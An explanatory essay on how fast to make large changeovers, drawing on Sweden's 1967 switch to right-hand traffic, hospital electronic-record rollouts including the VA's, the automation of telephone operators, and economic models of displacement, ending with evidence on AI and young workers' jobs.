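Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right everywhere at once, at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, because keeping both rules in force would have caused fatal head-on collisions. An old hospital, by contrast, can stay open to protect patients until its replacement works. Sweden had about 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. Baldwin, an American road official, notes in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that no earlier switch had involved so many vehicles.

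Norway, Finland and Denmark already drove on the right, and accidents involving Swedish cars abroad or foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of vehicles crossing the border. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, so their drivers sat beside the kerb and could not easily see past the vehicle in front before overtaking.

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected driving on the right. Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963, by almost six to one. Officials' estimates of the cost rose during the delay, from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million (about $120 million) in 1967.

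### The preparation and the night itself

The government set up a commission to run the change and paid for most of it with a special tax on vehicles. Over the next four years, road authorities rebuilt junctions and bus stops, revised about 800 sets of traffic signals, and replaced or added an estimated 220,000 signs. They put up many of the new signs early and covered them. Old road markings were yellow, so crews painted the new ones white while traffic still kept left, leaving the heads off some arrows until the last day. The authorities told drivers to obey the yellow lines until the change and the white ones afterwards.

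Buses were harder to adapt because before 1963 they all had doors on the left, and after the switch passengers would have stepped out into traffic. Operators rebuilt about 3,500 buses and bought about 4,000 new ones, 1,500 of which had doors on both sides and could run both before and after the switch.

Some jobs had to wait until just before the switch or after it. Crews could not remove tram platforms until the trams stopped running, a few hours before the switch. Stockholm's engineers did not want to install vehicle detectors for right-hand traffic while cars still kept left, so most of the city's signals ran on fixed timings at first.

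Drivers could not practise in advance either. In simulator tests, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had stayed on the left throughout. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad had similar results. The commission therefore concentrated its teaching in the days just before the switch and the weeks after. Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, and, according to Popular Science, a song telling Swedes to keep right reached number five in the charts.

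*Tredje lagutskottets utlåtande nr 56 år 1966* (1966), a report by a committee of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, describes the commission's plan for the night. The commission proposed banning most motor traffic from 1 to 6 a.m. so that crews could move signs and repaint roads undisturbed, with an hour at the end to check their work. Taxis, scheduled buses and emergency vehicles could keep driving, but nearly all vehicles had to stop ten minutes before the change, cross to the right and wait. The commission wanted this pause because a driver whose watch ran a few minutes slow would otherwise have been on the wrong side. The ban lasted five hours in most places and 28 hours in Stockholm.

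Sweden also lowered speed limits. The limit in towns fell from 50 to 40 km/h, while the limit was 90 km/h on motorways and, on other roads, 60 km/h for two days and then 70. For the first days, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians which way to look.

### Why mixing is the danger

If a share p of drivers keep right, the rest keep left, and drivers meet at random, the chance that two oncoming drivers follow different rules is 2p(1−p).

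| Drivers keeping right | Meetings in conflict |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

If the share p of drivers who have switched rises evenly from 0 to 1 over T days, the share of meetings in conflict, 2p(1−p), averages 1/3. Total conflicts are therefore proportional to T, and the shortest change is the safest. With a million meetings a day, a four-week change produces about 9.3 million conflicts and a one-day change about 333,000. Harm per day doesn't rise with speed, so the speed exponent is 0. Going slower doesn't lower the peak either, because half of all meetings are in conflict when half the drivers have switched, however long the change takes.

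A voluntary trial would be especially dangerous for the volunteers. The first drivers to keep right would be in the path of nearly every oncoming car, while drivers who kept left would rarely meet a volunteer. No sensible person would go first, so a gradual voluntary change would never start.

In the model, any driver may meet any other, which isn't true across a sea. Okinawa drove on the right for 33 years while the rest of Japan drove on the left, and this didn't endanger traffic because no road joins them. Canadian provinces that had driven on the left switched at different dates in the 1920s, when few cars crossed between them. Sweden could in principle have switched county by county, but by 1967 busy main roads ran through all its counties, and drivers would have had to change sides at every county boundary.

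Drivers also see each other coming and may brake or swerve, so a conflict in the model would not always lead to a crash. The model implies that an instant change does no harm, but some drivers would forget to switch sides. If one driver in 200 was on the wrong side at any given moment in the four weeks after an instant switch, about 1% of meetings, or 280,000, would be conflicts. That is still far fewer than the 9.3 million from four weeks of mixing. The model's main omission is that a one-step change makes everyone a beginner on the same morning. Pedestrians have to learn to look in the opposite direction for traffic however drivers change over, and there may be too few police and helpers to support everyone at once.

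Sweden's police board made a similar argument about practice when it objected to the commission's proposal for even lower limits in the first three days, 30 km/h in towns and 60 km/h elsewhere. The board expected these limits to keep many drivers at home. It wanted everyone on the road as soon as possible, because it thought it would be dangerous if some groups got used to the new traffic later than others. Bus companies also objected, because many of their automatic gearboxes changed gear at around 30 km/h and would have shifted back and forth all day. The town limit ended up at 40 km/h.

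### The accident record

Popular Science reports 157 accidents nationwide on the first day, far below the usual number, and few of them were serious. On the Monday after the change there were 125 accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays.

Over the first two months, according to Baldwin, fatal accidents were well below average for the time of year, and total accidents were about average. Cyclists and moped riders had more injury accidents than usual in the early weeks. A survey for the commission found that the average driver had lapsed into left-hand habits at least once. A report in late October found that about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the switch.

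Road deaths fell 18%, from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967. A motion in the Riksdag (1968) gives lower, preliminary counts of 1,060 deaths in 1966 and 903 in 1967, a fall of 15%. Deaths then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,307 in 1970, almost the same as before the switch, according to official statistics.

The switch probably didn't cause the whole fall in deaths in 1967, because only four months of the year came after it. For those months to account for all 236 fewer deaths, deaths in them would have had to drop by about half. Some of the fall more likely came earlier in the year, after a rule requiring pedestrians to obey traffic signals took effect in January. Another Riksdag motion (1968) puts the number killed or injured at 24,931 in 1965, 22,743 in 1966 and an estimated 21,000 to 21,500 in 1967. Total casualties therefore fell faster in 1966 than in 1967, the year of the switch.

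### Why so few people died

Baldwin rules out one simple explanation. Traffic was down only very slightly in the first weeks, too little to explain the lower accident totals.

Lower speeds probably helped. A Swedish government bill (1967) reported that temporary speed limits, used at busy or slippery times for over six years, had been very effective at reducing accidents, especially serious ones. An average number of accidents with unusually few deaths is roughly what slower traffic should produce.

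Fear probably helped too. Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987) reported that John Adams of University College London argued that people take more care when they perceive danger, and that the switch gave Sweden a "national false sense of insecurity". Drivers also expected each other to make mistakes. Someone who turned into the wrong lane that September was likely to meet a driver who was watching for that mistake. Someone who switched sides during a slow, voluntary change would not have had that protection. This kind of alertness wears off, and the fall in deaths was also temporary. *Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976*, a Swedish review of road safety measures, found that some groups of road users later knew the rules less well than they had just after the switch.

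Both Riksdag motions gave much of the credit to stricter policing and public information. Those measures, the lower speed limits and the fear all affected the whole country in the same weeks, so their effects are very hard to separate.

A fourth explanation is that driving on the right was safer in Swedish cars. Roesel tested this in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (2017) with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen so that its accident record matches Sweden's. He matched the records after 1967, when Sweden and the other countries all had cars suited to their side of the road, and then compared them in earlier years. The usual method matches the records before a reform and compares them afterwards. Roesel told Popular Science that driving cars unsuited to their side of the road had raised risk by about a third, and that an earlier switch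 could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. He also said that the lower speed limits and other measures were probably not the reason for the fall.

If he is right, the switch permanently reduced road deaths but growing traffic hid the gain, and without the switch Sweden would have had roughly 1,740 road deaths in 1970 instead of 1,307. That is possible, since Elvik notes that deaths in highly motorised countries rose almost without interruption until about 1970. But the estimate relies on other countries being a good guide to what would have happened in Sweden, and the quick rebound in 1968 looks more like the result of people becoming less careful again than of growing traffic.

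Iceland made the same change on 26 May 1968. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) reports that deaths fell substantially there too, and classes both countries as cases in which road users more than offset a danger that planners had expected. Iceland had only about 200,000 people, so its yearly road deaths were few enough to vary a lot by chance. Still, both countries expected a spike in harm and neither had one in road deaths, which is decent evidence that a well-prepared switch can avoid it. Neither case shows what would have happened if the switch had been badly prepared.

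### What Sweden did in stages

Sweden switched to driving on the right in one step but made almost all the related changes gradually. It could prepare early anything that worked under both rules, such as buses with doors on both sides, or that could stay out of use until the day of the change, such as covered signs. Afterwards, it also raised the temporary lower speed limits in stages. The commission had proposed keeping them for at least a month and then lifting them according to traffic and accidents. By the end of October, the motorway limit had gone up from 90 to 100 km/h and the general limit on rural roads from 70 to 80 km/h, and local authorities could raise the limit in towns.

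If Roesel's estimate of more than 4,000 deaths in 14 years is correct, nearly 300 people died each year, and the four years of preparation between the vote and the switch would have led to over 1,100 deaths. Switching in 1963, with the doors of every bus opening into traffic, might have killed more. In 1967 a member of parliament still wanted to postpone the switch. The Riksdag committee's *Tredje lagutskottets utlåtande nr 4 år 1967* (1967) describes his motion, in which he argued that a delay would spread the cost over more years and give time to improve the roads first. Better roads would have helped whichever side people drove on, but a delay would also have prolonged any danger from driving on the left in cars built for the right.

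The change would have been hard to reverse after 3 September. Going back would have meant another night of roadworks, and the simulator tests suggested that drivers who returned to the left would make more mistakes than if they had never switched. Without a trial or an easy way back, the planners had to find their errors beforehand. This is a good reason to prepare for a long time, even when the switch itself takes ten minutes.

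The same approach suits other systems where people or machines must follow a common rule when they meet. Over two days in 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail three inches inwards on most of their track so that their trains could run on northern lines. Crews had pulled many of the spikes in advance. Ireland changed its speed limits from miles to kilometres per hour on one day in 2005, because a sign reading "80" is dangerous if drivers have to guess the unit.

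A one-step change is much less necessary when equipment can handle both standards. The internet has used two versions of its addressing system side by side for many years because computers can support both and translate between them. Human drivers have no comparable way to combine driving on the left with driving on the right. Driverless cars can share the road with human drivers, however, because both keep to the same side.

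## Replacing paper with computers in hospitals

A hospital that replaces its paper charts usually switches within a day or a few days, for much the same reason that Sweden switched to driving on the right in one night. If one ward orders drugs on paper and another orders them on a computer, a patient who moves between them can get a dose twice or not at all. But a country can switch its hospitals one after another, so the main choices about pace are how many to switch at once and how long to wait in between.

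With computerised order entry, doctors order drugs and tests on a screen, so nobody has to decipher their handwriting. The software can also warn doctors about allergies and excessive doses. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, which pools earlier studies but excludes those of children, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71).

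In the first months, the same software can delay treatment and cause new errors. Doctors who used to write an order in seconds have to find the drug in a menu, where they may select one with a similar name by mistake. Nurses no longer hear about the order at the bedside and may not notice it on a screen.

Suppose a hospital has 100 preventable drug injuries a year using paper and will eventually have 47 a year using computers. If injuries run at triple the old rate for the first three months, the switch causes 50 extra injuries, and it takes about eleven months of normal use afterwards to prevent as many. So even a bad start can be worth it, though the patients injured at the start are not the ones who benefit later.

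### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerized order entry throughout the hospital over six days in 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) found that the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled, though they had expected fewer deaths. Of the 548 children who arrived after the switch, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate.

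*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no significant change in deaths after the intensive care unit of Seattle's children's hospital introduced similar order-entry software. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell across Stanford's children's hospital after it introduced order entry.

| Hospital | Patients | Months before / after | Death rate before | Death rate after | Estimated change (95% confidence interval) |
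|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 transferred children | 13 / 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% | Odds of death 3.28 times as high (1.94 to 5.55) |
| Seattle | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 13 / 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% | 18% lower (45% lower to 21% higher) |
| Stanford | 97,495 discharges | 82 / 18 | 1.01% | 0.72% | 20% lower (0.8% to 40% lower) |

The Pittsburgh and Stanford estimates adjust for differences between patients. The Seattle estimate is a rough calculation from unadjusted rates that assumes half the admissions came after the switch. All of the Pittsburgh children came from other hospitals, compared with only 284 of the Seattle children. The death rate among those 284 fell from 9.6% to 6.3%, but the group is too small to rule out a true increase of nearly half.

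Pittsburgh's preparation probably mattered more than the software. Before the switch, staff could order drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but afterwards they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Each order took about ten clicks and one to two minutes, so ordering a dozen drugs and tests for one child could keep a doctor at the computer for 12 to 24 minutes. The hospital had no order sets for intensive care, which are ready-made lists that let a doctor order everything usual for a condition at once. It had also moved drugs from the wards to a central pharmacy, which *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) lists among the causes of delay.

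Seattle had order sets ready and let staff enter orders before a child arrived. Stanford switched two years after the Pittsburgh results came out, so its planners could prepare for the same problems with order sets and extra staff to help on the wards. These precautions plausibly explain much of the difference, but nobody tested them separately.

*Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter about the Pittsburgh study, listed five changes that the hospital had made together, only one of which was order entry. The hospital could have kept drugs on the wards for the first few months and moved them later, which would have made the switch safer and shown which change caused trouble.

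All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result. Pittsburgh's five months after the switch ran from November to March, when more children have serious infections, while the 13 months before it included every season. Stanford's long "before" period included other improvements, such as a rapid-response team that began work in 2005. The Seattle and Stanford studies also measured death rates over periods long enough to obscure a short rise in deaths. If deaths in the Seattle unit had doubled for one month and then returned to normal, the roughly four extra deaths would have raised the 13-month death rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

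### Seventeen hospitals that switched in a day

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 American hospitals that introduced new electronic records in 2011 or 2012 with 399 others in the same regions. They used data for the 90 days before and after each switch from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The comparison helps separate the effects of the switch from those of other events, such as a bad flu season, which should have affected both groups.

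At the 17 hospitals, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, an increase that could be due to chance (P = 0.06). After adjusting the results and comparing them with those from the other hospitals, Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents. According to Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears*, this was also true for sicker patients and for hospitals that had switched from paper.

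All 17 hospitals that Barnett and colleagues studied switched in a single day, so the study is good evidence that a one-day switch within a hospital doesn't usually kill many people. It can't show whether a staggered switch would have been better or worse, because they excluded hospitals that staggered theirs, as NEJM Journal Watch points out.

An average over 17 hospitals can also hide a large rise in deaths at one of them. If the hospitals were equally large and the death rate doubled at one and stayed the same at the other 16, the overall rate would rise from 6.74% to 7.14%, almost exactly the unadjusted rise in the study. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the study could easily have missed it. The study also provides little evidence about children, and the problem in Pittsburgh involved children who needed drugs within minutes.

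### How long the first months last

In *Medication errors* (2005), Shulman, Singer and colleagues studied a 22-bed intensive care unit in London that switched from handwritten to computerized prescriptions. A pharmacist recorded errors 28 weeks before the switch and 2, 10, 25 and 37 weeks after it. Errors affected 6.7% of handwritten prescriptions and 4.8% of computerized ones, and the error rate for computerized prescriptions fell over time.

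*Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies of hospitals and clinics that replaced one computer system with another. At one large hospital group, reports of medication safety problems among children rose fivefold, then returned to their earlier level within three months. An eye clinic needed six months to regain its usual speed. At Intermountain, a hospital network in the western United States, emergency patients waited longer, and waiting times took up to a year to recover.

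Most of these dips follow the J-curve that economists found when firms adopt computers, in which performance falls before it rises. But new-patient visits and laboratory tests at Intermountain were still below their old levels when the study ended. Intermountain switched its regions at different times, so researchers could compare the early ones with regions that had not yet switched.

Some software problems last until the hospital fixes them, however experienced its doctors become. At another hospital system, warnings about drug interactions increased sixfold after the switch, and doctors ignored most of them. Staff then adjusted the software, which halved the number of warnings.

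### The Veterans Affairs rollout

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for more than 9 million veterans. It already had electronic records, but the system was over 30 years old and three attempts to replace it had failed. In 2018 the VA signed a $10 billion contract with the software company Cerner, which Oracle later bought, for a system that the armed forces were also adopting.

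In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched its first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record system in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to fix problems there, then launched the system at four more sites in Washington, Ohio and Oregon between March and June 2022. VA went ahead with those launches despite warnings that the system had caused serious problems in Spokane, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Official who oversaw VA computer system that caused havoc in Spokane charged*.

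VA's inspector general found that at least 149 patients had been harmed, according to Military Times' *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (2026). Some referrals, follow-up appointments and laboratory orders had disappeared from view, so a doctor could order a test without knowing that nobody had received the order. RealClearPolitics' *Washington Keeps Rewarding Oracle* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Oracle, gives a figure of over 11,000 misdirected orders at one site. MeriTalk's *VA Watchdog Flags Ongoing Challenges With EHRM Program* reports that the inspector general counted 360 outages, severe slowdowns and other major faults at the first five sites.

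VA itself disclosed in 2023 that the system had played a role in more than 4,400 cases of harm, from "minor" to "catastrophic". Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that VA later confirmed these included six deaths. The two counts of harm use different definitions. No matching count exists for the old system, which must have harmed some patients too, so the size of the spike is unknown.

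A nurses' organisation says that reports of safety problems tripled after a switch and were still up to 1.7 times their original level over the next two years. VA replies, in a letter that FedScoop's *VA secretary* describes, that staff were reporting more and patients were not suffering more harm. Better reporting probably explains some of the increase. But reports at the children's service in Miake-Lye and colleagues' review were back to normal in three months, so the two-year increase lasted too long to blame mainly on staff getting used to a new system.

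In April 2023 VA halted all further launches except one, at a hospital in North Chicago that it shares with the military. It said it would resume once productivity, clinicians' experience and the system's reliability had clearly improved, but the announcement set no numerical targets. Bloomberg's *Oracle $16 Billion VA Health Software Scores Badly in Internal Report* (2024) reported that, a year later, fewer than one in five users told a VA survey that the system let them provide high-quality care. Only about 22% had found their training helpful. In December 2024 VA announced that it would restart in Michigan in 2026.

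### The 2026 restart and its gate

Four Michigan hospitals switched over on 11 April 2026. Four sites in Ohio and Kentucky followed by early June, three in Indiana in August, and Cleveland and Anchorage in October. That made 13 sites in about six months, compared with six in the three and a half years to March 2024. The Michigan hospitals offered fewer appointments around the switch, which gave staff more time for each patient. VA also stopped letting each site modify the software, a practice it blames for many of the early faults, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage*.

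The results so far look much better than those of the first launches, but most come from VA itself. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (November 2026) reports that, according to VA officials, the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets. GAO had not checked whether the targets measured the right things or whether the data were reliable, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026). A survey of users was still incomplete seven months after the first Michigan launch.

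VA also says the system has had no outages in twelve months, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deploys Federal EHR to 3 Indiana Hospitals*. That is an improvement for staff who used to lose access to their patients' records, but an outage count would not have included the lost orders, which disappeared while the system was running. The number of unresolved safety problems is a more relevant measure. An Oracle executive estimated at a hearing in November that between 1,000 and 1,800 patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old, according to FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors*. She also said such tickets take weeks or even days to resolve, which is hard to reconcile with her estimate.

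Deaths are too rare to be a good measure for deciding whether a rollout should continue. Suppose the six deaths and 4,400 other harms all happened before the halt in April 2023, by which time the first five sites had used the system for a total of about 76 site-months. That is about one death every 13 site-months. The four Michigan hospitals had about eight site-months of use between their launch and the next one. At the old rate, there would have been a 53% chance of no deaths in that time even if VA had fixed nothing. But there would have been more than 450 recorded harms of all kinds, enough to show quickly whether the system had improved. Harms would need to be defined carefully, because staff can make the count look better by reporting less.

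Congress came closest to setting a real condition for further launches. It withheld 30% of the programme's $3.4 billion until July 2026 and required VA to deliver a cost estimate and a schedule for each site. VA also had to certify that the existing sites had returned to their baseline performance and that four launches in a row had gone without incident. But VA was certifying its own work, and four hospitals that launched on the same morning could count as four successful launches even though none could have applied lessons from the others. Eight of the year's 13 launches had also happened by early June, before the July date. Harris testified in September that VA still had not given Congress a cost estimate, and the launches continued in October.

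VA announced in March 2025 that it would add nine sites to the four in Michigan, over a year before it had any results from Michigan. This timetable made it harder to let the results at one group of sites decide whether to launch at the next. In Gauteng, too, the officials who could have stopped the transfers of psychiatric patients were trying to meet a deadline. GAO has asked VA to bring back plans for an independent assessment of how the system works in practice. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations* lists that recommendation as still open in August 2026. Such an assessment would be most useful if a bad result automatically postponed the next launch.

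VA plans to switch 26 more sites in 2027, starting in January, at about the same monthly pace as in the six months from April 2026 but for twice as long. To finish all 170 by November 2031, as planned, it would then have to switch nearly three a month. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan has asked how VA will support its hospitals properly when some of the people who led the Michigan switch have moved on to Ohio, according to FedScoop's *VA’s renewed EHR rollout ‘has been phenomenal’ so far, secretary claims*. If each hospital needs the same experienced staff in its first weeks, the number of those staff should limit the pace.

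The halt protected patients at hospitals that had not yet switched, but Spokane kept using the faulty system while VA tried to repair it. More than five years after the Spokane launch, VA's secretary told Congress the department was "going to go back" and deal with problems at the first sites (Nextgov, *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites*, 2026).

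## Automatic telephone exchanges and the operators they replaced

Automatic telephone exchanges worked well enough for callers, but most of the harm fell on the operators who lost their jobs. In 1920 most American callers still asked an operator, nearly always a young woman, to connect them by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network through regional companies, employed more women than any other firm in the country. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

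As Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) explain in *Answering the Call of Automation*, AT&T automated because its network was outgrowing its switchboards. Each new subscriber might want to call any of the existing ones, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of telephones, and large cities needed ever more operators. In the 1890s, inventors had developed switching machines that let callers dial for themselves. AT&T began adopting them in 1919, generally in larger cities first. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T converted its last exchange to dial in 1978.

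Each exchange took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to cut over. In a city of under 100,000 people, one cutover usually converted every subscriber. The change was sudden within each city but gradual across the country because cities switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939, so an operator in Lowell could keep her job 14 years longer than one in Lawrence.

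The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because demand for calls grew faster than AT&T automated. The national total therefore would not have shown any harm from automation.

### What became of the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates when cities switched to automatic exchanges in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Most of their analysis covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%.

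Individual operators were harder to trace because most women changed their surnames when they married. The researchers followed about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, using FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and both groups with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. A local slump would have hurt the neighbours too, so it should not distort the result much.

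The table shows the effect of a cutover on women who had been operators at the earlier census, in percentage points.

| Ten years later | Aged 16–20 at first | Aged 21–25 at first | Aged 26 or over at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The effects on younger women's employment are uncertain, and the estimate for ages 21–25 could easily be due to chance. Many young operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. Older operators had more to lose because the job was often their career. The older women who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the occupations of similar operators in cities without a cutover.

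Because the census is taken only every ten years, the census comparison misses most of the temporary harm and captures only the losses that remained years later. In 1933 the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 51 had work, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

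AT&T could have avoided many dismissals without delaying any cutover to automatic switching. According to its internal memos, staff turnover was as high as 40% a year. At that rate, if AT&T had filled vacancies only with temporary staff while it prepared for a cutover, an exchange with 100 operators would have had 36 of them left after two years and 22 after three. Most of these could have kept their jobs, because automatic exchanges still needed some operators for long-distance calls and enquiries. But turnover was probably much lower among older women, and this policy would have protected them only if AT&T had offered them the remaining jobs first.

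### The women who came after them

Girls who reached working age after a cutover could no longer count on one of the most common jobs for women their age. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women who worked. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators dropped by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. The new jobs were slightly worse on average, especially for teenagers, who were more likely to become waitresses than secretaries.

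Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young, white, American-born women. The estimated change in the share of these women who were working was +0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes a fall of 0.66 points, so the data can't quite rule out that no other jobs replaced the lost ones, though the growth in similar occupations makes this unlikely.

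Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs arose because employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company would otherwise have hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might now hire a stenographer to take notes. Cheaper calls do not explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover.

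The recovery also depended on the state of the economy. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after cutovers. When few employers are hiring, even a small loss of jobs can last. Postponing a cutover until the slump ended might have protected these women better than spreading it over several years in good times.

Young white women also had better alternatives than many other workers. The study found no sign that they pushed other groups out of office or restaurant jobs. It also found no clear fall in wages, though its wage estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

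### When worthwhile automation goes too fast

The operators' losses do not show that AT&T automated too quickly, since everyone else may have gained more than the operators lost. When the gains are larger, the usual advice is to let firms automate and compensate those who lose out. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms can automate too fast even when automation is worthwhile and the government does not care about equality.

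In the model, automation lowers wages in one occupation and raises them in another. Workers in the first can move to the second, but chances to move come at random. Some movers spend time unemployed or retraining, and all permanently lose some productivity because their old skills do not fully transfer. Their income drops at first and then partly recovers. They would like to borrow against their future pay, but lenders won't let them.

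A worker might lose $1,000 this year because of automation and gain $1,500 ten years later because the economy is richer. At 3% interest, the later gain is worth about $1,116 today, so she would be better off if she could borrow at that rate. But if she cannot borrow and is behind on her rent, she might be willing to give up $2 in ten years for $1 now. The later gain is then worth only $750 to her, so automation has made her worse off.

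A firm deciding whether to automate compares its costs and profits at the market interest rate and ignores the effect on other people's wages. If everyone could borrow freely, this would waste nothing, because a dollar of lost wages would be worth as much to the firm as to the workers. When workers cannot borrow, a dollar of wages lost in the first years hurts them more than it benefits the firm. Slowing automation shifts some of their income to those early years, when they need it most, much as a loan would. Unlike in Aghion and Blanchard's model, fast automation can do harm here even if it does not stop new firms from hiring.

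Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of the model to American data, including unemployment benefits and income tax. With no intervention, half of the eventual automation takes 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years. If automation follows a simple exponential curve, about 27% of it would be complete after ten years under the policy, compared with 35% without it. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. A permanent tax would keep reducing output after the displaced workers had moved or retired.

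The benefits are modest. For workers in automated occupations, the policy is worth the same as a 0.80% rise in consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but an earlier working paper version, *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put it at 4%. Such a large revision suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on modelling choices, even if the argument for slowing automation is sound.

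Direct payments might do better, because they can reach displaced workers without making everyone else wait for cheaper goods. In the model, a government that could fully relieve the workers' shortage of cash would have no efficiency reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi reply that governments rarely can, and that the taxes needed for large payments would also do damage. They estimate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax does. The total bill would be vastly larger than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. But that programme was small, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, so the comparison is stronger evidence of what Congress has been willing to spend than of which policy is better.

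A tax on automation also has practical problems. Officials would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them, and foreign competitors, which the model does not include, might automate while domestic firms waited.

The argument applies to workers whose income will recover, because a loan would help them. It applies less well to the older telephone operators, many of whom were no longer working ten years later and had little future pay to borrow against. They needed a pension, a job in another exchange, or a cutover late enough for them to retire first.

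### Losses that last a working life

Early industrial Britain may have taken much longer to adjust than the 25 years or so in Beraja and Zorzi's model. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46%, real wages rose by only about 12%, and the profit rate doubled. Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable, and that owners took most of the gains until they had reinvested enough for wages to catch up. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123% (Allen, quoted in Conversable Economist 2019).

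The catch-up came too late for someone who worked from 1790 to 1840. Average growth was slow, and some workers' earnings fell outright. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by well over half between 1805 and the 1830s, as more people entered the trade and power looms spread.

*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) uses newer data to dispute that owners took most of the gains. Crafts agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker. But when he measured wages against the prices of what workers produced, instead of what they bought, wages roughly kept pace with productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. He attributes the slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours new technology, cites his figures for 1770 to 1820, which show wages rising by 12% and GDP per worker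 by 16%.

This disagreement matters for policy because, if Crafts is right, there would have been much less profit to tax and share out. It matters less for how long hardship can last, since even by his figures wages rose only 12% in fifty years. Machines, population growth and war all contributed to the hardship. England's population nearly doubled between 1780 and 1830, and more than twenty years of war with France pushed up food prices.

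### AI and young workers

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records to compare occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The first version of the paper, published in August 2025, estimated the gap at 13%.

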